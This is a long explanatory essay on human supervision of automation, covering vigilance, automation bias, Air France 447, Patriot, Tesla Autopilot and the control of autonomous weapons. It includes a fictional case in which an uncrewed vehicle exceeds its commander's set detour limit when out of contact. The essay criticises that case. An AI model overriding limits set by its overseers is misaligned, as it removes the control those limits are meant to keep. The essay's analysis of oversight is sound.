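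Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely keep running for several minutes, a person may have time to diagnose the fault. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

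### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge also thought people could not watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour. The evidence came from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had studied the problem for Britain's wartime radar operators. For two hours, his participants watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 15 per cent of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

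The participants still caught most of the signals, so "impossible" is too strong for that result. But they had about 24 signals an hour to look for, while the supervisor of a reliable machine may wait months for a single failure. Asking operators to write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention. Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Automatic alerts help with vigilance but encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually announced important events. When the aid missed an event, these students responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no aid, even though the gauges showed the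 event correctly to both groups.

The more a machine does, the worse people tend to cope when it fails. In 2014, researchers combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, then measured how closely this ranking matched the ranking by performance. A score of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average score was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task manually. People also tended to understand the situation less well as automation increased, although only five of the 11 experiments that measured this found a loss.

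The trade-off appeared sharpest when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. The scores for those designs were +0.68 and −0.90. This supports leaving people some part in choosing what to do, but the −0.90 rests on only two experiments, and the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of these experiments reasonable, but doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in complex systems, which they regard as essentially unpredictable. Accident investigations can show what happens in those systems, but they cover only the cases that ended badly.

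### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the French investigators at BEA. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection.

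| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right seat said "I have the controls" and raised the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot said they had lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left display became correct again |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning began, and the pilot flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose |
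| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings ended as the aircraft hit the Atlantic |

The original fault was minor. The crew needed to hold a suitable nose angle and engine thrust until the airspeed readings returned. Instead, the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. To recover, the pilots would have had to lower the nose decisively.

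The copilots took the controls at once but never understood what was happening. Neither mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning began, and BEA thinks the noise may have kept them from recognising the warning. The pilot flying may also have thought that the aircraft was going too fast, or that an Airbus could not stall, which was no longer true once the stall protection was off. The flight director had disappeared and then returned with an instruction to raise the nose.

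The equipment confused them further. The other copilot switched the source of the flying pilot's data to give him a valid speed, but this kept the wrong speed on his display for longer. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted, so a correct action seemed to set off the alarm. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack directly.

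Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or the procedure for unreliable speed readings there. BEA concluded that the safety system relied on crews to keep control and quickly identify the right procedure. This crew first lost control of the aircraft's path, which made the problem harder to diagnose.

Automation bias explains little of this, because the pilots failed to act on a correct warning. A takeover can fail because a supervisor trusts the machine too much or too little, and the supervisor has to know which is the risk while several alarms are sounding.

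### Patriot crews after 2003

The US Army faced the same problem after its Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could be alert at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley worked on the Army Research Laboratory's answer. He had described the likely problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him he had predicted everything that went wrong.

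The laboratory's recommendations focused more on training than on keeping crews awake. Before the war, training had concentrated on certifying crews for duty, and the Army's inquiry criticised its "rote drills". Hawley wanted operators to face difficult, ambiguous cases and learn from experience when to trust the system. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, but it did not substantially lengthen training or adopt the new approaches researchers had recommended.

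Hawley eventually concluded that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects an "unreasonable performance expectation". He bases this on 35 years of work with Patriot and on mistakes during operational tests, but he gives no measurements of crews' vigilance before and after the changes. His examples of organisations that stay alert, such as nuclear submarines and aircraft-carrier flight decks, suggest that reliable supervision is possible with long practice and a culture of expecting trouble, but few car owners have either.

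### Watching the driver

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. For years, the car checked this mainly by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. Tesla later began using a cabin camera as well.

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles. By April 2024 it had reviewed 956 crashes and identified at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. Since drivers in experiments take over in 2.7 seconds on average, most of those drivers would probably have had time to brake or steer if they had been looking.

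In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks. Four months later, NHTSA closed the first investigation and opened another into whether the update was adequate. Updated cars had continued to crash, and part of the update was optional and easy to reverse. In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress called on NHTSA to act on misuse of Autopilot and of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

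A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. In an IIHS study of 14 people who used Autopilot for a month, about half of the attention warnings came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Someone reading a phone could satisfy the sensor by nudging the wheel. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is better, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

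Other carmakers also had weak safeguards. When IIHS rated 14 partly automated systems in 2024, it rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The ratings are based on the design of the safeguards, not on crashes. It is unclear how much these systems distract drivers. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

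### What helps

Giving people more time is the most dependable improvement. For a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second, each extra second of warning requires sensors to detect the problem 30 metres further away. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and radio links between vehicles over new kinds of alert, which they expect to save little time. Replacing a light with a sound or vibration is an exception, and it is inexpensive. Banning handheld devices should also help, if drivers comply.

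Better displays can remove a specific source of confusion. After the Air Inter crash, for example, Airbus added two zeros to the vertical speed display. Evidence that better displays help in general is weaker. The 2014 analysis found no sign that clearer displays reduced the harm from a breakdown, but it had too few experiments to rule out a benefit. In takeover experiments, alerts that showed the direction of a hazard did not make drivers take over faster, though they may have helped them choose a better response.

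Training works best for situations that people can rehearse. In experiments, drivers take over about a second faster in their second emergency than in their first, but the two emergencies are often similar. Operators can also learn to distrust an aid. In a 2008 experiment in Berlin, people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail, though some still followed wrong advice.

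Operators cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence when the instructions do not fit. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this argument, treating variation in how people work as an asset that procedures and automation depend on. This is a good reason to teach operators general strategies and let them practise, but such training does not give them more time to act.

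Attention monitoring can detect when a driver looks away and can slow or stop the car if the driver does not respond. It has not been shown to restore the driver's understanding of the scene, and NHTSA's second investigation shows that its effect on crashes can be doubtful.

Shared control keeps the person involved, for example by having the driver steer while the car adds a gentle force. This avoids a sudden handover, and the 2014 analysis offers some support for keeping people active in choosing what to do. But shared control can also add work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made each decision and then had to check the computer's. The PARTS results suggest that lane-keeping systems have only a small benefit.

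### When a veto is worth having

A veto prevents some wrong actions and some right ones, and its value depends on the balance:

benefit = wrong actions stopped × harm each would have done − right actions stopped × harm from not acting

In 2003, Patriot fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. As a rough illustration with invented rates, assume that a crew with a veto would have stopped half of the wrong shots and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the right ones. On average, the veto would have saved one aircraft and let through about half a missile. With 900 incoming missiles and the same two friendly aircraft, it would still have saved one aircraft but let through 45 missiles. A veto that is valuable on a quiet patrol can therefore be dangerous in a mass attack.

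The crew can stop wrong shots only if it has time to judge them and some evidence independent of the machine's classification. A person who always agrees with the machine only adds delay. A veto is also more useful when stopping the machine is safe, as it is for a robot arm but not for an aircraft in a stall.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, include similar conditions for meaningful control. People must understand how the system makes decisions, have means of intervention that work, and have enough time to make an informed choice. Official requirements are often weaker. Hawley writes that American air-defence systems must be under "positive human control", but that nobody has clearly defined the term and in practice it may mean little more than a "warm body" at the console.

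When a veto doesn't meet these conditions, its main effect is to shift blame onto the person who holds it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb responsibility for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe crash, for example, prosecutors charged Uber's test driver and not the company.

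In July 2026, Texas authorities charged a Tesla driver with manslaughter after the car crashed into a house and killed a woman, according to Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports. The driver had a working override and used it, for whatever reason, so this case is very different from one in which a driver had two seconds to correct the car's mistake.

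French courts have disagreed about how far Air France and Airbus were to blame for the crash of Flight 447. In 2023 a court acquitted both companies because it found no certain causal link between their errors and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000. According to Airways, it found that the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including icing of the speed probes and inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

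## Where does human control lie when it must be set in advance?

When a crew has 16 seconds to answer a missile, most of their control over the response comes from earlier decisions. Someone wrote the rule for firing, limited where and when it applies, tested it and switched it on. Several writers argue that human control over fast machines consists of these decisions. Others reply that these decisions give people too little control to count as human control.

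Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says that a person stays in control of a machine by being able to predict what it will do where it is used, and to correct it when it does something else. If the machine acts too fast for correction, or out of radio contact, control depends entirely on prediction. The people who set it up must then foresee the situations it will meet and choose criteria that match their purpose in all of them.

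### An airliner off its route

In an invented case, a destroyer is patrolling a narrow sea during a crisis, and its captain fears an air attack. The captain has activated a doctrine statement for automatic fire, and the firing key is at green. The statement covers any track that is below 4,000 metres and within 30 kilometres, closes at more than 150 metres per second and would pass within 2 kilometres of the ship. Only a friendly military transponder reply exempts a track. The officers who wrote the statement ignored civilian codes because an attacker could copy one. They relied on the altitude condition to protect airliners, which cross the area at 11,000 metres.

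One evening, an airliner 75 kilometres from the ship loses cabin pressure. Its pilots descend towards 3,000 metres, where people can breathe without masks, and turn towards the nearest airport, on a path that takes them over the ship. The airliner descends at 30 metres per second and approaches the ship at 200 metres per second. After just under four minutes, it drops below 4,000 metres, 28 kilometres from the ship. It now meets every condition, so the ship fires.

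### Bounds that people choose

In *Bounded Autonomy*, the Dutch human-factors researcher Schraagen argues that no weapon in use today is fully autonomous, because people activate each one and program its criteria for selecting targets. Schraagen builds on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people reason with a simplified model of the world. A machine likewise acts independently only within a simplified model. Schraagen separates "mission autonomy", which covers the system's task and constraints, from "platform autonomy", the machine's freedom within those constraints. Designers, testers, planners and others, often hundreds of people in all, decide the task and constraints.

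On this view, people controlled the destroyer's shot. The officers chose the altitude and ignored civilian codes, and the captain decided to activate the rule. This helps establish who should answer for the deaths, but it does not show that anyone could have prevented them once the rule was active.

Eggert, another contributor to the same book, similarly objects that having control before activation does not show that it is unnecessary afterwards. Schraagen agrees but replies that crews can still stop most defensive systems. He argues that anyone who wants such control over the rest must distrust their criteria or their testing, since tests should have revealed any behaviour that users did not intend.

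That relies heavily on testing, and Schraagen himself warns that test conditions often differ from conditions of use. The destroyer's crew would have checked the rule against local air traffic, but they might have watched for months without seeing an emergency descent. He suggests testing more scenarios when the risk is greater, but this would help the airliner only if someone thought to include an emergency descent.

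### Extending a person's will, or replacing it

Much of this debate concerns the phrase "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013 while calling for regulation of autonomous weapons, and applied it to individual attacks. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that if the phrase requires a person to control or oversee each attack, it amounts to a disguised ban on autonomous weapons. Such a requirement would also rule out missile defences that navies have used for decades.

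Wood instead looks for control in what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", where people set the rules, rather than the "firing loop", where the machine carries them out. For example, a weapon might find tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration but be unable to tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. They can also limit its range, give it a smaller warhead or require several sensors to agree. Each limit removes some possible outcomes. Wood calls the weapon "will-extending" if its users understand it well enough to foresee what it will do, even though nobody can recall it.

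In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter account with two conditions. Under "tracking", a system must respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Under "tracing", its actions must lead back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of them. Wood rejects the tracking condition, using an office thermostat as an example. If a colleague with a medical condition visits, there is a moral reason to warm the room, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. Wood argues that the owner still controls the thermostat and has just forgotten to adjust it.

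The destroyer fails the tracking condition because its rule doesn't respond to the presence of passengers on the aircraft. Wood could still say that the captain controlled the weapon, provided the captain understood the risk. He compares such cases to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, knowing that civilians might be inside. He also counts firing blindly into the air as controlling the gun, though in a criminally negligent way. This view keeps the shooter responsible, but it means that a person can have control in Wood's sense and still endanger everyone nearby. The tracking condition may be too strict for a thermostat, but it identifies what the destroyer's rule lacked.

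Wood's other category, "will-offloading" systems, is more useful here. These leave the final decision to a person who tends to defer to the machine, as can happen with software that recommends targets. The Patriot crew that approved the shot at the Tornado was in the loop, but by that test it probably had less control than a captain who studies a rule closely and then lets it run. However, a captain who activates a standard set of rules without studying them has also offloaded the decision.

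### Directives signed before the event

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a procedure for properly setting human control in advance. It follows the advance care directives that patients have signed since the 1970s to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, that they would not want near the end of life. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" for periods when nobody could usefully intervene because the machine acts too fast or so little happens that people stop paying attention.

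Before signing the directive, the commander would work through the operation in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down fast decisions to examine each one, and speed up slow missions to a pace that people can follow. The commander would need to know how the system reaches decisions, what makes it stop and how likely different outcomes are. The directive would describe the system, the conditions it suits and the missions it may carry out. It would also set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the system must keep.

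Devitt also borrows informed consent from medicine. A patient's directive loses force if doctors withheld relevant facts, and similarly, a commander who receives only part of the information cannot take full moral responsibility. Directives should also cover what the machine will not do. For example, they should specify whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat.

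The destroyer's officers already do some of this when they review doctrine statements before a deployment. Devitt's procedure would add a slow examination of the four minutes before the shot, ideally with someone who knows civil aviation and would think of a cabin failure. It would also require the captain to say whether shooting down an airliner is worse than letting an attacker through, so that the rule could reflect the answer.

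But Devitt warns that advance care directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and even long conversations seldom cover what actually happens. Devitt hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, since designers can restrict their functions and a machine will not change its mind. But when a directive does not fit a patient's situation, a relative or doctor can interpret it, whereas the destroyer's software would apply its rule even then.

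### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to give the machine some room for interpretation. They would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Devitt uses that term for authorising a set of bounded actions in advance, but Hepworth and colleagues base it on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and subordinates work out how to achieve it. They argue that constant control wastes the speed of autonomous machines and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

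In one fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden, and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to ask for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves afterwards, and the story presents the outcome as a success.

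The decision was sensible because waiting might have killed the soldier. But the machine exceeded its limit when nobody could be consulted, which is when a limit set in advance matters most. Here that risked only a few minutes' delay, but a weapon that exceeded its limits in the same way could kill people its commander had meant to protect.

On the destroyer, a machine that understood its captain's intent might recognise an emergency descent and hold fire, even if the written rule allowed it to shoot. But if it were free to depart from the rule, it could also fire at a track that the rule excluded. The captain could let it depart from the rule only to hold fire, but an attacker might then imitate an airliner in distress. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that a machine's grasp of intent depends on the context. They propose shaping its choices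 through constraints, preferences and training with human commanders, so people must still foresee what the constraints need to cover.

### Has control become meaningless?

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, think the history of air defence counts against treating these weapons as unproblematic because they work within strict limits, as supporters often do. They catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that human control has become meaningless in two ways. Operators often cannot deliberate, because the machines are too fast and the tasks too complex. Control has also come to mean less over time as designers have automated one function after another, leaving people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

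They also argue that this practice has created an unspoken norm. At least 89 armed forces operate air-defence systems, and few have openly debated how much a person should do. As crews and governments grow used to passive supervision, they come to regard it as appropriate. Diplomats may then agree on a stricter standard than the one built into the weapons in service.

Bode and Watts hold that control at the moment of use matters more than control during research and development. It requires operators to understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, to know the situation around them, and to be able to question the machine and abort an attack. On the destroyer, the watch would have to know that the rule ignores civilian codes, notice that the descending aircraft is an airliner, and turn the key within four minutes. If they lack any of this knowledge, the key gives them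 little real control.

The Patriot record supports this account, because its automatic mode gave crews few chances to influence an engagement. The Vincennes is a weaker example, because the main computer had the correct altitude and people decided to fire. Four systems chosen because they failed also cannot show how often supervision succeeds. The US Navy's key and its preference for a deliberate human decision suggest that the norm has not fallen equally everywhere.

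Control at the moment of use also requires time. An airliner at 3,000 metres comes over the radar horizon about 240 kilometres from the ship, and at 200 metres per second it takes 20 minutes to arrive. The destroyer therefore had no good reason to respond automatically to aircraft at that height and speed. The officers could have limited automatic fire to missiles flying just above the waves, which may leave no time for approval, and required approval for everything else. This rule would have satisfied much of Bode and Watts's demand, but the officers would still have had to set it in advance.

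### Situations nobody foresaw

Even careful people cannot list every situation in advance. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody expects, and are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure quickly causes the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built.

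His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Scharre retells it:

1. Moisture from a leaking seal reached an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps.
2. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed and their water could not get through. A repair tag hid the light that showed the valve's position.
3. The reactor shut down, but it was still hot and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, while its indicator failed.

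All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was simple, and someone planning for any one of them could have dealt with it.

Scharre thinks complex weapons can have the same kind of accident. Testing cannot cover every combination of conditions, and even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors in every 1,000 lines of software. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would probably do no harm. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line, their computers shut down, a problem that testing had not revealed.

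A person can sometimes catch such a failure. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide within minutes whether the warning was real. He used knowledge that nobody had put into the system: he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

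Perrow's critics doubt that such accidents are inevitable. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. They found remarkably few serious accidents, which they attributed to constant training, backups and a willingness to let junior staff halt an operation. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island was a management failure. A similar valve had stuck open at another American plant 18 months earlier, and the warning had not reached the operators.

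Calling accidents inevitable also means little without knowing how often they will happen. Suppose 100 ships run automatic rules every day. If each ship has a one in 100,000 chance of a disastrous error per day, the fleet will have one about every three years. If the chance is one in 10 million, the fleet will have one about every 270 years. An error is inevitable in the long run at either rate, but a navy might accept only the lower one. Perrow's critics show that good organisations can lower the rate. If Perrow is right, though, nobody can calculate it reliably beforehand, because the calculation would omit whatever nobody had foreseen.

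### The same error everywhere

Identical machines can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 20 ships each have a one in 100 chance of misjudging a certain kind of aircraft. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 misjudge it is practically zero. If they run the same software with the same flaw, the average number of errors stays the same, but the chance that all 20 misjudge it rises to one in 100.

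Scharre considers the risk of repeating the same mistake a central difference between automatic and human decisions. People in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, so thousands of them are very unlikely to fail identically. They can also stop after the first disaster. He argues that a Patriot system could have kept destroying aircraft misidentified in the same way as the Tornado if nobody had been able to halt it.

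Human errors are less independent than this suggests, since the Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the system. Doctrine statements also vary somewhat, because each ship writes its own. But they rely on shared software, and the transponder fault aboard USS Gettysburg turned up across the fleet. Different rules do not help much if every ship receives the same wrong identity for a track.

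### Opponents who learn the rule

An enemy will look for weaknesses that no accident would reveal. It may break into the software or feed false data to the sensors. It can also exploit the behavior of a system that is working perfectly, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". An attacker who learned the destroyer's rule could approach just below the rule's minimum speed, or send cheap decoys that meet every condition until the ship ran out of missiles.

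When control is set in advance, a crew needs the machine to be predictable, but an opponent can exploit that predictability. If the destroyer's officers exempted aircraft transmitting civilian transponder codes, the airliner would survive, but an attacker could transmit a civilian code and be exempted too. Keeping the rules secret and changing them often makes this deception harder. However, secrecy also prevents airlines and other outsiders from pointing out gaps in the rules.

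Scharre's civilian comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Prosecutors later accused a London trader of manipulating the market, but the causes remain disputed. Regulators have since introduced automatic halts for sudden price falls, which stopped trading more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. In a war, there is no regulator to impose a pause on both sides.

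### How time, area and ammunition limit the damage

People can limit the damage from an error even if they have not foreseen its cause. Scharre shows this by comparing weapons that home in on radar signals:

| Weapon | Time in the air | What a person chooses | Most targets it can wrongly hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, an American missile | About 4.5 minutes | A known or likely radar | One |
| Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon | More than 2.5 hours | An area that may contain radars | One |
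| A hypothetical drone that attacks without approval | 8 to 24 hours | An area to patrol | As many as it has missiles for |

All three could use the same sensor and software and so make the same error. But a HARM searches a narrow field of view for only a few minutes, which limits its chances of finding a wrong target. The person launching it can also consider whether the target radar stands among houses. Someone launching a Harpy can judge only the area as a whole, and may be unable to recall the weapon.

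Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose there is one harmless object per 1,000 square kilometres that the sensor mistakes for a target one time in ten. A HARM that covers 50 square kilometres has a one in 200 chance of attacking such an object. A Harpy flying at 180 kilometres an hour and searching a strip 10 kilometres wide would cover 4,500 square kilometres in two and a half hours. If it found no real radar first, its chance of attacking a harmless object would be about 36 per cent. A drone searching in the same way for eight hours would make between one and two wrong attacks on average, provided it carried enough missiles.

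A person who has to approve each of a Harpy drone's attacks could stop it after the first mistake. Without that approval, people have to rely on limits set in advance, and the same limits apply to the whole fleet. If 50 Harpies share a flaw, they can hit 50 wrong targets before anyone understands what is happening.

The destroyer's captain could limit the rule in the same way, to one hour, one sector and two launches, after which someone would have to reactivate it. These limits could save the next airliner, though not the first. If ten aircraft really attacked, the crew would have to approve further launches or reactivate the rule while under fire.

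## What do laws and official rules require?

The captain in the invented case could decide how tightly to limit an automatic rule. Official rules leave some such choices to the people in charge and take others away. American weapons policy mostly determines who must approve a system, while aviation rules limit how often a system may fail. In most countries a carmaker needs approval before selling an automated car, but in the United States carmakers certify their own cars.

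### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on automated weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The version of January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target:

| Category | What the weapon does once activated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets that an operator has selected | Aegis in Auto SM |
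| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets by itself, but operators can intervene | Aegis in Auto-Special, Patriot in automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | Selects and engages targets, and nobody can override it | A Harpy that its users cannot recall |

The first two categories roughly match "in the loop" and "on the loop". The Pentagon treats a weapon with both kinds of mode, such as Phalanx, as autonomous when deciding which reviews it needs.

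An operator may select a group of targets instead of a single one, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than any tank of a given model. A homing missile also counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the selected target will be in view when its seeker switches on. By Hawley's account, that assumption failed in 2003, when a Patriot crew launched a missile at a false track and its seeker found a real jet, killing a Navy pilot.

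Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator selected. A weapon's category can also depend more on policy than on engineering. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack.

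All these weapons must allow the people who command and use them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The standard does not require someone to approve each shot. A captain who studies a doctrine statement before activating it could meet the standard, so it is workable for missile defence but hard to enforce.

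Other requirements are more concrete:

- The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.
- Its displays must make clear what the operator has to do, what the system will do and what state the system is in.
- Developers must test it in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt.
- The people responsible must be able to explain and audit its technology and data sources.

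Under the first requirement, a weapon could not exceed its limit just because a request for guidance had not got through, as the vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' story did. The watch aboard USS Gettysburg lacked what the second requires, because nobody there knew that the transponder equipment had failed. A learned classifier would have difficulty meeting the fourth, since engineers can document how they trained it but may be unable to explain a particular answer.

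### The exemption for ships and bases

Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, three senior officials must approve it: the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before troops receive it, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research. The directive exempts a defensive weapon from this review if it meets all of these conditions:

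- Operators supervise it.
- It selects and engages materiel, meaning equipment, and not people.
- It defends a base with people in it, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard.
- Its purpose is to intercept attacks that leave very little time or that come in overwhelming numbers.

A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The exempted weapons still need testing, a legal review and room for human judgement. The exemption depends on how commanders use the weapon. A commander who wanted to send out an Aegis ship in Auto-Special to hunt enemy aircraft would need the senior officials' approval. That fits Scharre's argument that Aegis sets no precedent for robots that hunt on their own.

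The exemption is sensible for weapons that navies have used for decades and that crews can't operate by hand against a fast attack. But it appears to cover Patriot and Phalanx, whose automatic modes have killed friendly personnel. The restriction to materiel gives pilots little protection because, in military usage, an aircraft counts as materiel even with a crew inside.

Supervision may also be less effective than it sounds. Operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but a fast missile is within a Phalanx gun's range so briefly that nobody can veto the first burst. An operator may be able to prevent the next one, so this requirement does more to stop repeated mistakes than to stop the first.

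The directive sets no maximum error rate, but calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The directive does not cover mines, so it would not have applied to the CAPTOR mine, even though it selected its own targets with nobody watching.

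In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for annual reviews. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version. Just Security recommends that the new version define "target group" more tightly and explain how the categories apply to networks in which software plans an attack and separate weapons carry it out.

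### The UN talks

The directive binds only the US military. Governments have discussed international rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states make decisions by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

On 4 September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed on a set of elements for a future instrument, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, without a human operator's intervention. Aurel Sari, the lawyer who wrote the article, objects that "capable" could extend the definition to every sensor in a network that might send data to a weapon. Earlier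 drafts covered only parts that were functionally integrated with the weapon. They would have excluded a military weather station that sent data to a missile battery, because the battery could fire without it.

Read literally, the definition covers Aegis and Phalanx even when their crews operate them manually, because both can fire automatically. A government could argue that a system built to shoot down uncrewed missiles does not cause "loss of life", though such systems have killed people by mistake. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from the previous December, left room for a "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" but did not name any.

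That draft would have limited automatic weapons much as the destroyer's captain could. It would have required states to restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. States would also have had to ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time or that it could disable itself, and that it could not significantly change its own mission, for example by learning during use.

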